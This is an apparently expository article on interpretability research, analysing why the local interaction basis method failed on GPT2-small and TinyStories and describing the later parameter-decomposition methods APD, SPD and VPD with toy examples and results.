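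The forum summary seems to understate the result for TinyStories-1M. "Slightly" may fit a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of removable edges, but that rise halves the number of edges left to explain. The summary also understates the interpretability results. In it, Apollo Research writes that the group could identify "no modules or interpretable features" in the language models, but in the paper they interpret four directions in GPT2-small. All four track position, so the summary is accurate only for features of the language itself.

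## Why it failed on language models: the explanations and their evidence

LIB may have failed on language models because its assumptions were wrong, because of how the team applied it, or because the models have no sparse graph to find. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that language models represent more features than an ordinary basis has directions. They didn't test this, and several other explanations fit some of the same results.

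### More features than directions

Superposition could explain the failure because LIB can return at most one direction per dimension. If a layer with two dimensions represents five features, at least three of them can't have a direction of their own.

Small trained networks do arrange features in this way. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from researchers at Anthropic, describes networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover each one with a ReLU. When each feature was active a quarter of the time, the features settled 72 or 144 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners.

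Suppose five equally common features form such a pentagon and exactly one is active on each input. A basis direction that points at one feature has a value of 1 when that feature is active, 0.31 when either neighbouring feature is active and −0.81 when either of the other two is active. Only 40% of the direction's variance comes from the feature it points at. For N equally common features spread evenly over d dimensions, the share is d/N. If a layer of GPT2-small had 5,000 such features in its 768 dimensions, the share would be about 15%, and with 50,000 features it would be about 1.5%.

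The direction in this example still has its highest value on its own feature, so its top examples would look coherent, while other features would produce its middle and negative values. Directions 105 and 109 in GPT2-small showed this pattern. But a badly chosen basis could produce the same pattern without superposition, so these two directions alone can't show whether superposition is the cause.

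Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide more direct evidence from a small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with activations of width 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, or 16 tokens per dimension. They multiplied the model's matrices together to find the direct effect of each input token on the score of each possible next token, which they call a virtual weight. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

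They call such a connection an interference weight. It is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and arises because the connected features share too few dimensions. Learning it would not have helped a model with a separate weight for every pair of tokens. Because the tokens are known in advance, the example doesn't depend on any method for finding features, so it is stronger evidence than the success of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with room for 10,000 directions can return thousands of them whether or not the network has that many features.

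Having more tokens than dimensions isn't enough to prove superposition, because a network may need only a few properties of each token. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give modular addition as an example. In their network, a few sine and cosine directions were enough to locate every number. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only these directions and replaced the rest, over 90% of the embedding's dimensions, with averages, but it fell to 3% when they removed only these directions. This fits the superposition explanation well, since LIB and PCA both did reasonably well on this task, whose features fit easily into an ordinary basis.

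Prieto and colleagues also show that an ordinary basis can still be useful under superposition. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained autoencoders to compress these lists. The names of neighbouring months tend to appear together, and an autoencoder arranged the twelve months in a circle. Two directions are enough to locate a month on this circle, even though neither direction represents a single month.

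But PCA can find such a circle without gradients, so correlated features of this kind give LIB no advantage. They also seem to be a minority. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. LIB is a linear transformation, so it could at best help with the 522. These autoencoders are much simpler than language models, so the proportions may be quite different in GPT2-small.

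Superposition is also hard to reconcile with the theory behind LIB, which predicts that training favours networks that use fewer parameters than they have. A commenter on Apollo Research's summary pointed out that a network could have redundant weights and still represent more features than it has dimensions, but thought this would require a special, possibly fragile, relationship with the data.

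The superposition explanation would be doubtful if someone found an ordinary basis for GPT2-small whose directions people could interpret as well as they can interpret sparse autoencoder features. So far, the failures of LIB and PCA rule out only those two bases.

### Too little text for the gradients

LIB may also have failed on GPT2-small because the team gave it too little text. They suggest this as one reason LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, where they used much more.

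A shortage of text would distort some directions more than others. LIB's second rotation consists of the eigenvectors of a matrix, and errors in the matrix mix eigenvectors most when their eigenvalues are close together. Suppose the true matrix is diag(2, 1) and sampling adds an error of 0.01 to each of the two off-diagonal entries. The eigenvectors then rotate by about 0.6 degrees. If the true matrix is diag(1.00, 0.98), the same error rotates them by 22.5 degrees, so each estimated direction is a substantial mixture of the two true ones.

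In general, the first few directions LIB finds in GPT2-small, which have the most influence on the next layer, clearly track position, while the later ones are hard to interpret. Position is a property of every sequence, so 500 sequences are plenty for estimating it.

But the explanation doesn't account for the TinyStories-1M result. More text may have made the model's graph sparser, yet Apollo Research still reported no interpretable features or modules. If data were the main obstacle, interpretability should have improved more clearly too.

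The team could check whether GPT2-small had enough text by splitting the 500 sequences into two halves, computing the second rotation on each and comparing the directions. If most directions agreed closely, sampling error could not be the main reason they were hard to interpret. If only the position directions agreed, we could learn little from the other results about what LIB can do with enough data. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report this comparison.

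### Gradients through saturated attention

A reader of Apollo Research's summary suggested that the gradients could miss important influences in attention. The reader had considered a similar method but abandoned it because of this problem.

Attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax. With two positions, the weight on the first depends only on how much higher its score is. If the difference is s, the weight is

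$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

When s is 8, the attention weight is 0.9997 and its gradient is about 0.0003, so the softmax is called saturated. Raising s from 0 to 8 increases the weight by about 0.5, but multiplying the gradient at s = 8 by 8 gives only 0.0027, about half a percent of the actual change. Since LIB's basis depends on gradients, it could rank a direction as unimportant even though that direction determines where the model attends.

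Someone evidently on the team replied that they doubted this was the cause. The team had also evaluated gradients along a whole path from a baseline to the actual activations, with "qualitatively similar results". In the example above, this method would have recovered the full change of 0.5. The reply added that a saturated softmax really is insensitive to small changes, and that two nodes that always interact through one can exchange at most one bit of information, although that bit may matter a lot.

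The reply gives no figures and doesn't specify which networks the team tested, or whether they used the path to choose the basis or only to measure the edges. If they changed only how they measured the edges, the basis could still have been poorly chosen.

The results are a better reason to doubt the saturation explanation. The edges across GPT2-small's MLPs were also dense, even though MLPs contain no softmax. In the modular addition transformers, LIB's advantage in sparsity was more consistent across attention than across the MLP. Saturation could still affect MLPs indirectly, because LIB works backwards from the last layer, so a poor basis at one layer affects the bases at earlier layers. The explanation would be stronger if averaging the gradients used for the basis over a path greatly improved the results in attention layers.

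### One rotation for every input

The singular vectors of the Jacobian always give the sparsest interactions for a single input. But LIB has to use one set of directions for the whole dataset, and the team's method for choosing that set was an unproven guess.

The pentagon shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the next layer has one ReLU for each feature, whose input is the activation along that feature's direction minus 0.4. When the first feature is active, its ReLU receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the others receive negative inputs and stay off. The Jacobian therefore has a single nonzero row, which points exactly along the active feature. A researcher who looked at these rows one input at a time would find all five features.

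LIB combines the rows by averaging their products. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature i, the result is

$$M=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i w_i^{\top}=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every direction is an eigenvector of this matrix, so the matrix does not determine which rotation LIB should use. PCA does not determine it either, because the activations also vary equally in all directions. In any basis LIB returns, at least nine of the ten possible edges between its two directions and the five outputs are nonzero. A graph with the five features as nodes would need only five edges.

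In this example, the single rotation fails because of superposition. Different features are active on different inputs, so the gradients keep changing, and no two directions can suit them all. A single rotation can also fail without superposition if the network uses the same dimensions in different ways on different inputs. This makes the two explanations difficult to separate using the results on language models.

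The theory has a related weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues derive the interaction basis by assuming that activations and gradients vary independently, so that they can average each separately. Suppose that on half the inputs a direction has a value of +1 or −1, equally often, and a gradient of 0. On the other half, it has a value of 0 and a gradient of 2. The standard deviation of its value is 0.71 and the root mean square of its gradient is 1.41, so LIB multiplies them and gives the direction an importance of 1. But its attribution is zero on every input, because either its value or its gradient is zero.

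The theory paper also assumes that different layers are roughly independent. Bushnaq and colleagues call both assumptions strong, though they cite earlier work that used them with some success. They suggest that a method without these assumptions might need an overcomplete basis, a connection to superposition that they noticed before the LIB experiments were published.

The CIFAR-10 results count against the idea that a single rotation is always inadequate. LIB beat PCA between the two hidden layers in all five networks, even though the ReLUs there make the Jacobian vary from input to input. We don't know how much the Jacobians vary in those networks or in GPT2-small.

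A direct test would be to search for the rotation that needs the fewest edges, starting from LIB's rotation. A rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable parameters, so the search would be difficult but possible with gradient-based optimisation. If it found a much sparser graph, LIB's way of combining the Jacobians would be at fault. If it didn't, the problem would more likely be the restriction to 768 directions or the model itself.

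### ReLUs that fire on the same inputs

LIB also doesn't account for synchronised ReLUs, those that switch on and off on the same inputs.

When several ReLUs are synchronised, they act as a single linear block. A researcher can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights without changing the output, as long as the same neurons stay on. A block of n synchronised neurons with linearly independent inputs therefore has n² free parameters. Ten such neurons would have 100. Ten neurons that all fired on different inputs would have only 10, because a researcher can always scale up each neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones. Attention heads that attend to the same positions on every input allow similar changes.

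Synchronised neurons can't have cluttered the language models' graphs. If there were many of them, LIB would leave in place much of the network's freedom to change its weights without changing its output. But the graphs have nodes before and after each MLP and none for the neurons inside it. Mixing the weights of synchronised neurons changes neither the MLP's output nor its gradients on the data, so LIB would return the same basis and edges. The same is true for attention heads.

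At most, the team may have missed a chance to find a simpler graph by looking inside the MLPs. The ReLU argument also applies only approximately to GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, because GELU neurons don't switch fully on and off. The theory paper's contribution statement credits Cindy Wu with experiments on synchronisation, but the main text doesn't report their results. Counting the nearly synchronised neurons in GPT2-small would show whether there was much freedom of this kind to exploit.

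### Whether any basis would give a sparse graph

The explanations so far depend on there being a better basis in which interactions are sparse. Perhaps no such basis exists, and language models use many connections between features. Bushnaq and colleagues don't propose this, but later work makes it worth considering.

Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP of their one-layer model with a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using many features, few of which are active at once. They then computed the virtual weights among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters.

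Removing the least important 70% of the weights raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The second result is similar to LIB's on GPT2-small, where the loss was allowed to rise by up to 0.1. The comparison is rough, because Turner and colleagues pruned a much smaller model and removed weights from all its parts at once. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million weights, so an overcomplete set of features had not, on its own, produced a graph that anyone could read in full.

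Superposition may produce some of this density. If we use the five pentagon features as both inputs and outputs, there are 25 virtual weights. Each feature should affect only its own output, so only five of the weights are wanted. The other 20 are 0.31 or −0.81, because the features are not at right angles. The ReLUs suppress their effect on the output, but anyone who reads the weights directly will still see them.

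Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained it from two random seeds and compared the weights. The wanted weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained a network to reproduce a more complicated function of 128 features through 16 dimensions. In that network, the wanted weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so removing the smallest weights would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

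The weights in a language model are even harder to sort. Turner and colleagues counted a weight as helpful if removing it raised the average loss. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful. They estimate that tens of percent would remain even if they counted only clear cases. Interference therefore explains some of the density but probably not most of it.

But they estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. That 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, and removing all the others at once might do more harm than the separate measurements suggest. So whether the model counts as sparse depends a good deal on how much of its behaviour the graph has to explain.

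Some connections between overlapping features may also be useful. In the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", that word was reconstructed better with the other words present than in isolation. A method that treated every such connection as noise would remove information the network uses. If language models rely on correlations in the same way, even a perfect set of features might have many real edges.

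Turner and colleagues mostly blame the basis. They point out that a network can look dense in one basis and sparse in another, and that some of their transcoder features had several meanings. They suggest, for example, that the model may sort tokens by language or part of speech, which would let one connection replace many between individual tokens. This is possible, but they don't have such a basis yet. It is also hard to show that no sparse basis exists, because there are always more bases to try.

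According to Turner and colleagues, Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. The circuits for individual tasks became easier to interpret, but the models became less capable as their weights became sparser, although larger models improved this trade-off. So a language model can compute with few connections, but the loss of capability suggests that ordinary models benefit from having more. These results don't show whether an ordinary model would look sparse in a better basis.

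Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits, though small, can misrepresent how the model computes its answer. Transcoders trained so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones are more relevant to LIB, because they can describe a model after ordinary training. If they reproduced the model's behaviour as well as unrestricted transcoders do, that would be good evidence against the idea that language models have no sparse description.

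A model might also use few connections on each input but many over a whole dataset. If 1,000 kinds of text each needed their own 100 edges, the full graph would have 100,000 edges, although no single text used more than 100. This would reconcile LIB's dense graphs with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. For a similar reason, Olah and colleagues had earlier studied graphs for single prompts, which largely avoid the problem of interference weights.

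### The most likely explanation and how to test it

Superposition is the best-supported explanation. It would make LIB's directions hard to interpret and its graphs dense, and it is consistent with the better results on modular addition. The second-best-supported explanation is that LIB uses one rotation for all inputs. The pentagon example shows how a single rotation can fail, but nobody has measured how serious this problem is in GPT2-small, and it may largely be a symptom of superposition.

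Ranking the lack of any sparse basis above these explanations would be harder to justify, because features can interact densely and still be interpretable, and most of LIB's directions were not interpretable. The shortage of text probably matters less. It may have hidden an advantage of LIB over PCA in GPT2-small, but it can't explain the results on TinyStories-1M. The saturated attention explanation has little support after the team's reply, and the synchronised ReLU explanation has the least, because synchronised ReLUs can't have changed the graphs the team drew.

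The obvious experiment is to run LIB on a toy model with known superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report doing this, and neither do Olah and colleagues or Prieto and colleagues, who built suitable models. The network with 128 features in 16 dimensions would be a good choice because the researchers set its true connections and arranged them in eight separate blocks, so they could check LIB's features, edges and modules against the true ones.

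The experiment should begin with 16 features in the same 16 dimensions, so that an ordinary basis can represent them all. The features should lie at an angle to the neurons. They should also differ in how often they are active, because LIB can't choose between rotations when the features are all alike. The researchers would then increase the number of features to 32, 64 and 128. If the features were spread evenly, one feature could account for at most about 50%, 25% and 12.5% of a direction's variance, down from 100% with 16 features.

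If LIB recovered the first 16 features and then got worse at about this rate, superposition would be enough to explain its failure. If it already failed with 16 features, the single rotation would be the more likely cause. The network has no attention, and the researchers could generate as many inputs as they liked, so neither saturated softmaxes nor a shortage of data could affect the result.

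## What the authors kept and dropped when they turned to parameters

In January 2025, eight months after the LIB paper, four of its authors proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). APD splits a network's weights into a sum of parameter components, few of which the network needs on any one input. It doesn't look for a basis of activation space. On small networks with superposition, APD recovered features that no ordinary basis could separate, but it took too much compute and was too hard to tune for larger networks.

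### What connects APD to LIB

Braun and colleagues don't present APD as a repaired version of LIB. They never mention LIB, and they cite neither the LIB paper nor its companion theory paper. The closest they come to linking the two is saying that research on the dimension and degeneracy of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the network's parameters) "directly inspired" their work, but the studies they cite on it are by other groups.

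According to the paper's contribution statement, Lee Sharkey, the only one of the five authors who had not worked on LIB, had the idea of decomposing parameters into sparsely used directions and suggested the first versions of the training objectives. Bushnaq, with help from Mendel, then rebuilt one of these objectives around attributions and worked out the mathematical justification, so some of the parts that most resemble LIB came from people who had worked on it.

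In May 2024, Apollo Research was already recommending further work on methods inspired by the loss landscape but with fewer assumptions than LIB, and suggested that allowing for superposition might give more interpretable features. The person who doubted the saturated attention explanation in a reply also guessed that sparse, overcomplete representations "really are a thing", in which case no ordinary basis would decompose a language model well.

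That diagnosis alone would have led to sparse autoencoders, which already allowed for superposition. Braun and colleagues give several reasons for not using them. Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and larger ones split features into finer ones, so it is unclear which set the network uses. LIB had tried to make the connections between features in successive layers sparse, but nothing in autoencoder training does this. Splitting features also multiplies the connections, even when the layer does something very simple.

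Bushnaq has also argued that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions, each standing for an attribute such as size or cuteness. A circuit that stores a fact about elephants responds to one combination of attributes. If we describe the activations only by attributes, the circuit seems to read from dozens of features, although it depends on a single direction. Critics replied that such a model has no separate representation of an elephant, so the description in terms of many attributes is the accurate one. Bushnaq thought the difficulty would remain even if the model had another 50 dimensions containing a random code for each animal.

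In a post that same month, he and Bilal Chughtai argued more broadly that methods that decompose activations in isolation tend to find structure in the activations, which may come from the data, rather than the structure the model's computation uses. This objection applies fully to PCA but less to LIB, because LIB's second rotation depends on what the next layer does with the activations.

### Three losses

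APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector, $\theta^*$. A parameter component $P_c$ is another vector of the same length, so it is also a complete set of weights for the network, although most may be zero. For example, a language model might store the fact that the sky is blue in small adjustments to many weights in several layers. Braun and colleagues expect these adjustments to form a single vector. Removing it should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

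APD starts with a fixed number of components and trains them by gradient descent. The faithfulness loss makes them add up to the original weights:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta^*_{l,i,j}-\sum_c P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $l$ labels the weight matrix, and $i$ and $j$ label its rows and columns.

The minimality loss makes a few components sufficient on each input. APD first estimates how much each component matters for the output on input $x$:

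$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{l,i,j}\frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_{l,i,j}}\,P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum estimates how much removing the component would change output $o$, and the formula takes the root mean square over all $d$ outputs. APD then adds up only the components with the largest attributions, runs the network with the resulting weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. It sets the average number of active components per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more components than others.

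These two losses have a useless solution, in which one component equals the whole network and the others are zero. The simplicity loss rules this out by penalising the rank of each active component's matrices, meaning the number of independent directions they read from. Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly, because rank changes in jumps, so APD instead minimises the sum of the $p$-th powers of the matrices' singular values, usually with $p$ = 0.9. A matrix with one nonzero singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1, while a matrix of the same overall size with two singular values of 0.71 has a penalty of about 1.46.

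Braun and colleagues derive the losses from the principle that the best description of data is the shortest. A description of what the network does on one input lists the active components and the strength of each rank-one piece in them. With 128 components, each entry in the list takes 7 bits. If a strength also takes 7 bits, two separate rank-one components take 28 bits when the network uses both and 14 when it uses only one. A single component that merges them takes 21 bits in either case. Merging therefore shortens the average description if the two pieces occur together more often than apart. If a strength took 14 bits, they would have to occur together more than twice as often as apart. The researcher has to choose the precision of the strengths, and that choice determines how finely APD divides the network.

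A decomposition can satisfy all this and still be meaningless. Suppose 99 of 100 components are unrelated networks that each do one task well, and the last is the original network minus the sum of the other 99. The components add up to the original network, and one is enough for any input, but they may have nothing to do with how the original network works. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the output stay the same when the unused components are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. Checking every combination would take too much computation, so APD relies on the attributions instead.

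The method also assumes that mechanisms combine by adding their weights, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This assumption held approximately in their toy networks, and current theories of computation in superposition satisfy it. Whether it holds in ordinary trained networks is an open empirical question.

### Point by point

| | LIB | APD |
|---|---|---|
| What it decomposes | Activations of each layer | Weights of the whole network |
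| Most pieces it can return | Width of the layer | Set by the researcher |
| Pieces in use on one input | Generally all | A few |
| Measure of importance | Gradients and activations | Gradients and weights |
| How it finds the pieces | Linear algebra | Training |
| Result | Graph of features and edges | List of components |

The two methods have more in common than the table suggests. Suppose a component consists of one rank-one matrix, $uv^{\top}$, which reads the activation along direction $v$ and writes the result along direction $u$. The gradient of an output with respect to a weight is the activation entering that weight times the output's gradient at the neuron the weight feeds. If $a$ is the list of activations and $g$ the list of gradients, the component's attribution for that output has the size of

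$$(g\cdot u)\,(v\cdot a).$$

This is zero if the activation has no part along $v$ or if the output doesn't respond to changes along $u$. Much like LIB, APD therefore ignores directions along which the activations are always zero and directions that don't affect anything later in the network.

The theory behind LIB starts from the same product of activations and gradients, but Bushnaq and colleagues averaged the two separately. APD multiplies them on each input, so it doesn't need to assume that they vary independently. In the earlier example, LIB gave an importance of 1 to a direction that was active only when its gradient was zero. APD would give zero attribution on every input to the part of the weights that reads from that direction.

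This also changes what counts as degeneracy. In the LIB theory, a parameter is free if changing it leaves the output the same on every input in the dataset. If a model needs a fact on only one input in 10,000, the weights that store the fact are not free, even though removing them should make no difference on the other 9,999. APD looks for directions in parameter space that are degenerate on some inputs and not on others, and finds these sets of inputs itself. Like the LIB theory, APD uses degeneracy to remove what the network never uses, but it also uses degeneracy to separate mechanisms that the network needs on different inputs.

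Moving from activations to parameters removes the limit that prevented LIB from representing superposition. A single matrix between two layers of width 768 has 589,824 weights, so its parameter space can hold thousands of components without being overcomplete, even if the directions they read from are overcomplete in the layer's activation space. Braun and colleagues expect a network to have fewer mechanisms than parameters.

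An APD component can also span several layers. LIB described a computation across layers as a path of features joined by edges, and the researchers had to find these paths by eye or with a search for modules. APD is meant to group weights that work together into the same component from the start. Braun and colleagues criticise methods that reduce each interaction to a single number, because the number leaves out how the parts interact. They direct this criticism at other work on circuits, but it applies equally to LIB's interaction graph.

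Unlike LIB, APD needs training and a guess about the number of pieces. It also kept one of LIB's suspected weaknesses. Braun and colleagues warn that gradient attributions become unreliable when attention saturates, an objection a reader had raised against LIB. They suggest integrated gradients as a possible remedy. Since APD needs a separate backward pass for each output, they also propose using the random-sign shortcut from the LIB experiments to save computation.

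### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the case that an ordinary basis can't handle. Their network squeezes five inputs through two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Each input is active 5% of the time, with a value between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction that represents one input. After training, the five directions form a pentagon, the arrangement for which LIB cannot choose a rotation.

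If only the first input is active, setting the other four columns of $W$ to zero barely changes the output, because the ReLU already removes most of the interference they cause. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each of which keeps one column of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere. These rank-one matrices add up to $W$. A singular value decomposition of $W$ could return at most two components, because $W$ has rank two.

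APD found components close to these five matrices, and to the corresponding 40 in a network with 40 inputs and ten dimensions. To measure the match, the researchers took each column of $W$ and found the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and a size ratio of 1 means the columns are equally long.

| Network | Mean cosine similarity | Mean size ratio |
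|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, so the directions are nearly right. The columns are about 11% too short in the smaller network and 6% too short in the larger one. Since the components still add up to $W$, the missing parts must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the components learn small amounts of one another's columns to reproduce the interference in the original output.

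These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't measure whether the columns ended up in separate components. A single component equal to all of $W$ would score exactly 1 on both. The paper's plot of the learned weights for the smaller network is better evidence, because it shows that each of the five components corresponds to one input.

For the smaller network, Braun and colleagues also had to compute the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network, a change that didn't help in other experiments. They call training in this setting very brittle and blame the strong interference between five features in two dimensions. The network with 40 inputs was easier, which is mildly encouraging for larger networks.

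They didn't run LIB on either network, but it would have failed because it can find only a limited number of directions. APD therefore passed a test that LIB can't pass, although the network was very simple and the answer was already known.

### More functions than neurons

The network in the next experiment had to compute 100 functions with only 50 ReLU neurons. It received 100 inputs, each active 1% of the time, and for each input $x_i$ it had to return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The trained network did better than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, but when one input was 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2.

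Braun and colleagues decomposed the weights into and out of the neurons. They started with 130 components because some become permanently inactive during training. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each one mostly used the same neurons as the original network did for its function.

To check that the components worked separately, the researchers removed half of them at a time. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those components. This test is more demanding than comparing weights because it also checks that unused components can be removed in random combinations, as the definition requires.

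The separation was incomplete, however, because some components also computed part of a second function. Removing them caused large errors whenever that function's input was active. When APD was allowed an average of 1.28 active components per input, slightly more than the one active feature expected, it spread some functions over several components, but with an average of exactly 1 it more often put two functions into one component.

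A network with its 50 neurons split between two layers gave similar results, though more components handled two functions. But APD found components that spanned both layers, which LIB could only have represented as chains of edges. When the researchers limited the components to rank one in each layer, most of the problems with the allowance disappeared, because such a component can't fully represent two functions.

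These experiments may not settle whether APD can handle computation in superposition. Computation in superposition usually depends on few inputs being active at once, and Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended on this less than expected. They couldn't establish whether that was true, so they called the task "compressed computation" instead.

APD did worse on a network whose weights the researchers had written by hand. The network approximated four wave-like functions, using ten neurons for each, and a switch in the input turned each function on or off. Each neuron belonged to only one function, so the correct decomposition was unusually clear. APD's components still mixed some weights from different functions, and the published result is the best-looking one from many runs. The researchers think APD may have struggled because the network hadn't been trained by gradient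 descent.

### The costs

Braun and colleagues say that APD is currently suitable only for toy models, partly because of its memory use. Each component can be as large as the original network, and a bigger network probably needs more components. In the worst case, memory would grow with the square of the number of parameters. For GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, that would mean storing about 15 quadrillion numbers. They expect to avoid this by restricting components to low rank and few layers. They also argue that the resources APD needs should fairly be compared with those needed to train sparse autoencoders on every layer and then find the connections between them.

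The tuning may be a more serious problem. APD often needed extensive adjustment before it found the correct solution, and the results depended heavily on the relative weights of the losses. The simplicity loss had a weight of 0.7 for the network with five inputs and 20 for the network with 40 inputs. The researchers could recognise a good setting because they knew what the components should look like. Nobody could do this on an unfamiliar network, and the search for modules in LIB's graphs had the same weakness. A low total loss wouldn't show that a setting was good, because the weights affect which decomposition has the lowest total.

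APD's description of a network also depends on how the computation is divided between layers. If two networks do the same computation, one in a single layer and the other over several, the simplicity loss may be higher for the second because it adds up ranks layer by layer. LIB was meant to give a description that stays the same when a network's parameters change but its computation doesn't, and APD only partly achieves this.

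### Two later methods

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 to reduce the approach's computing requirements and its sensitivity to settings. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to store, while an unrestricted component takes 589,824.

SPD also replaces gradient attributions with small auxiliary networks that learn to estimate how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. The output should therefore stay the same when a subcomponent with an importance of 0.2 is multiplied by any factor from 0.2 to 1, while a subcomponent with an importance of 1 is left intact. Another penalty keeps the importances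 low. The random scaling tests whether unused parts can be removed in any combination, which APD could only approximate, and SPD no longer needs a fixed number of active components.

On toy models, SPD recovered the known mechanisms better than APD and avoided the shrinkage that had left APD's columns too short. But SPD splits a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several layers, into many subcomponents. Researchers then have to group these, which is part of the problem that LIB's search for modules was meant to solve.

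Local loss landscape decomposition, which Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced in 2025, is closer to LIB in method. It computes the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the difference between the network's output on an input and a reference output. It then looks for low-rank directions in parameter space, so that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input. LIB also decomposed a collection of gradients, but it took them with respect to activations and fitted a single set of perpendicular directions to the whole dataset.

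## Whether parameter decomposition did better on language models

LIB had also worked on toy networks before it failed on language models, so the early successes of parameter decomposition were weak evidence that it would do better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later decomposed a complete, though small, language model. Its core team works at the interpretability company Goodfire, and three of them also co-wrote the APD paper. Many of the parts they found have a recognisable meaning, and the model needs only a few of them at a time. There is much less evidence that the parts interact sparsely or form separate circuits.

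Other researchers had already applied SPD, the successor to APD, to a single layer of GPT2-small. But according to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody using SPD had tested a decomposition by removing the most damaging combination of supposedly unused parts.

### Looking for the worst combination

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes this check in training. It keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and the auxiliary network that estimates their importance, now at each position in the text. It also keeps the rule that unimportant subcomponents should be removable in any combination.

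SPD tests this rule with random combinations, which can miss harmful ones. Suppose 100 subcomponents counted as unused do affect a token's score, with 50 raising it by 0.1 each and 50 lowering it by 0.1 each. If we multiply each subcomponent by a random number between 0 and 1, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. If we remove only the 50 that raise it, the score falls by 5. VPD uses gradients to search for harmful combinations like this one, and trains the decomposition to withstand both these and random ones.

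VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs. Without this penalty, one rank-one matrix could combine two mechanisms that the model never uses together. The team noticed that, despite the penalty, some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the activation along their reading direction was positive or negative.

### A four-layer model in ten thousand pieces

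The team trained its own transformer on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters. It has four layers, compared with twelve in GPT2-small, but the same activation width of 768. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. It used about 10,000, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each position.

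How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones the researchers leave on. The last column of the table gives the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
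| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model keeps only the important subcomponents, its loss rises by 0.23, so the typical probability it gives the correct next token falls by about a fifth. This figure covers all the decomposed matrices at once, whereas the limit of 0.1 in the LIB experiments applied to one set of edges at a time. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because VPD removes pieces of weight matrices and LIB removed connections between features.

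The decomposition does less well when subcomponents are removed in combinations chosen to do harm. Removing some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents ruins the model's predictions. The team measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

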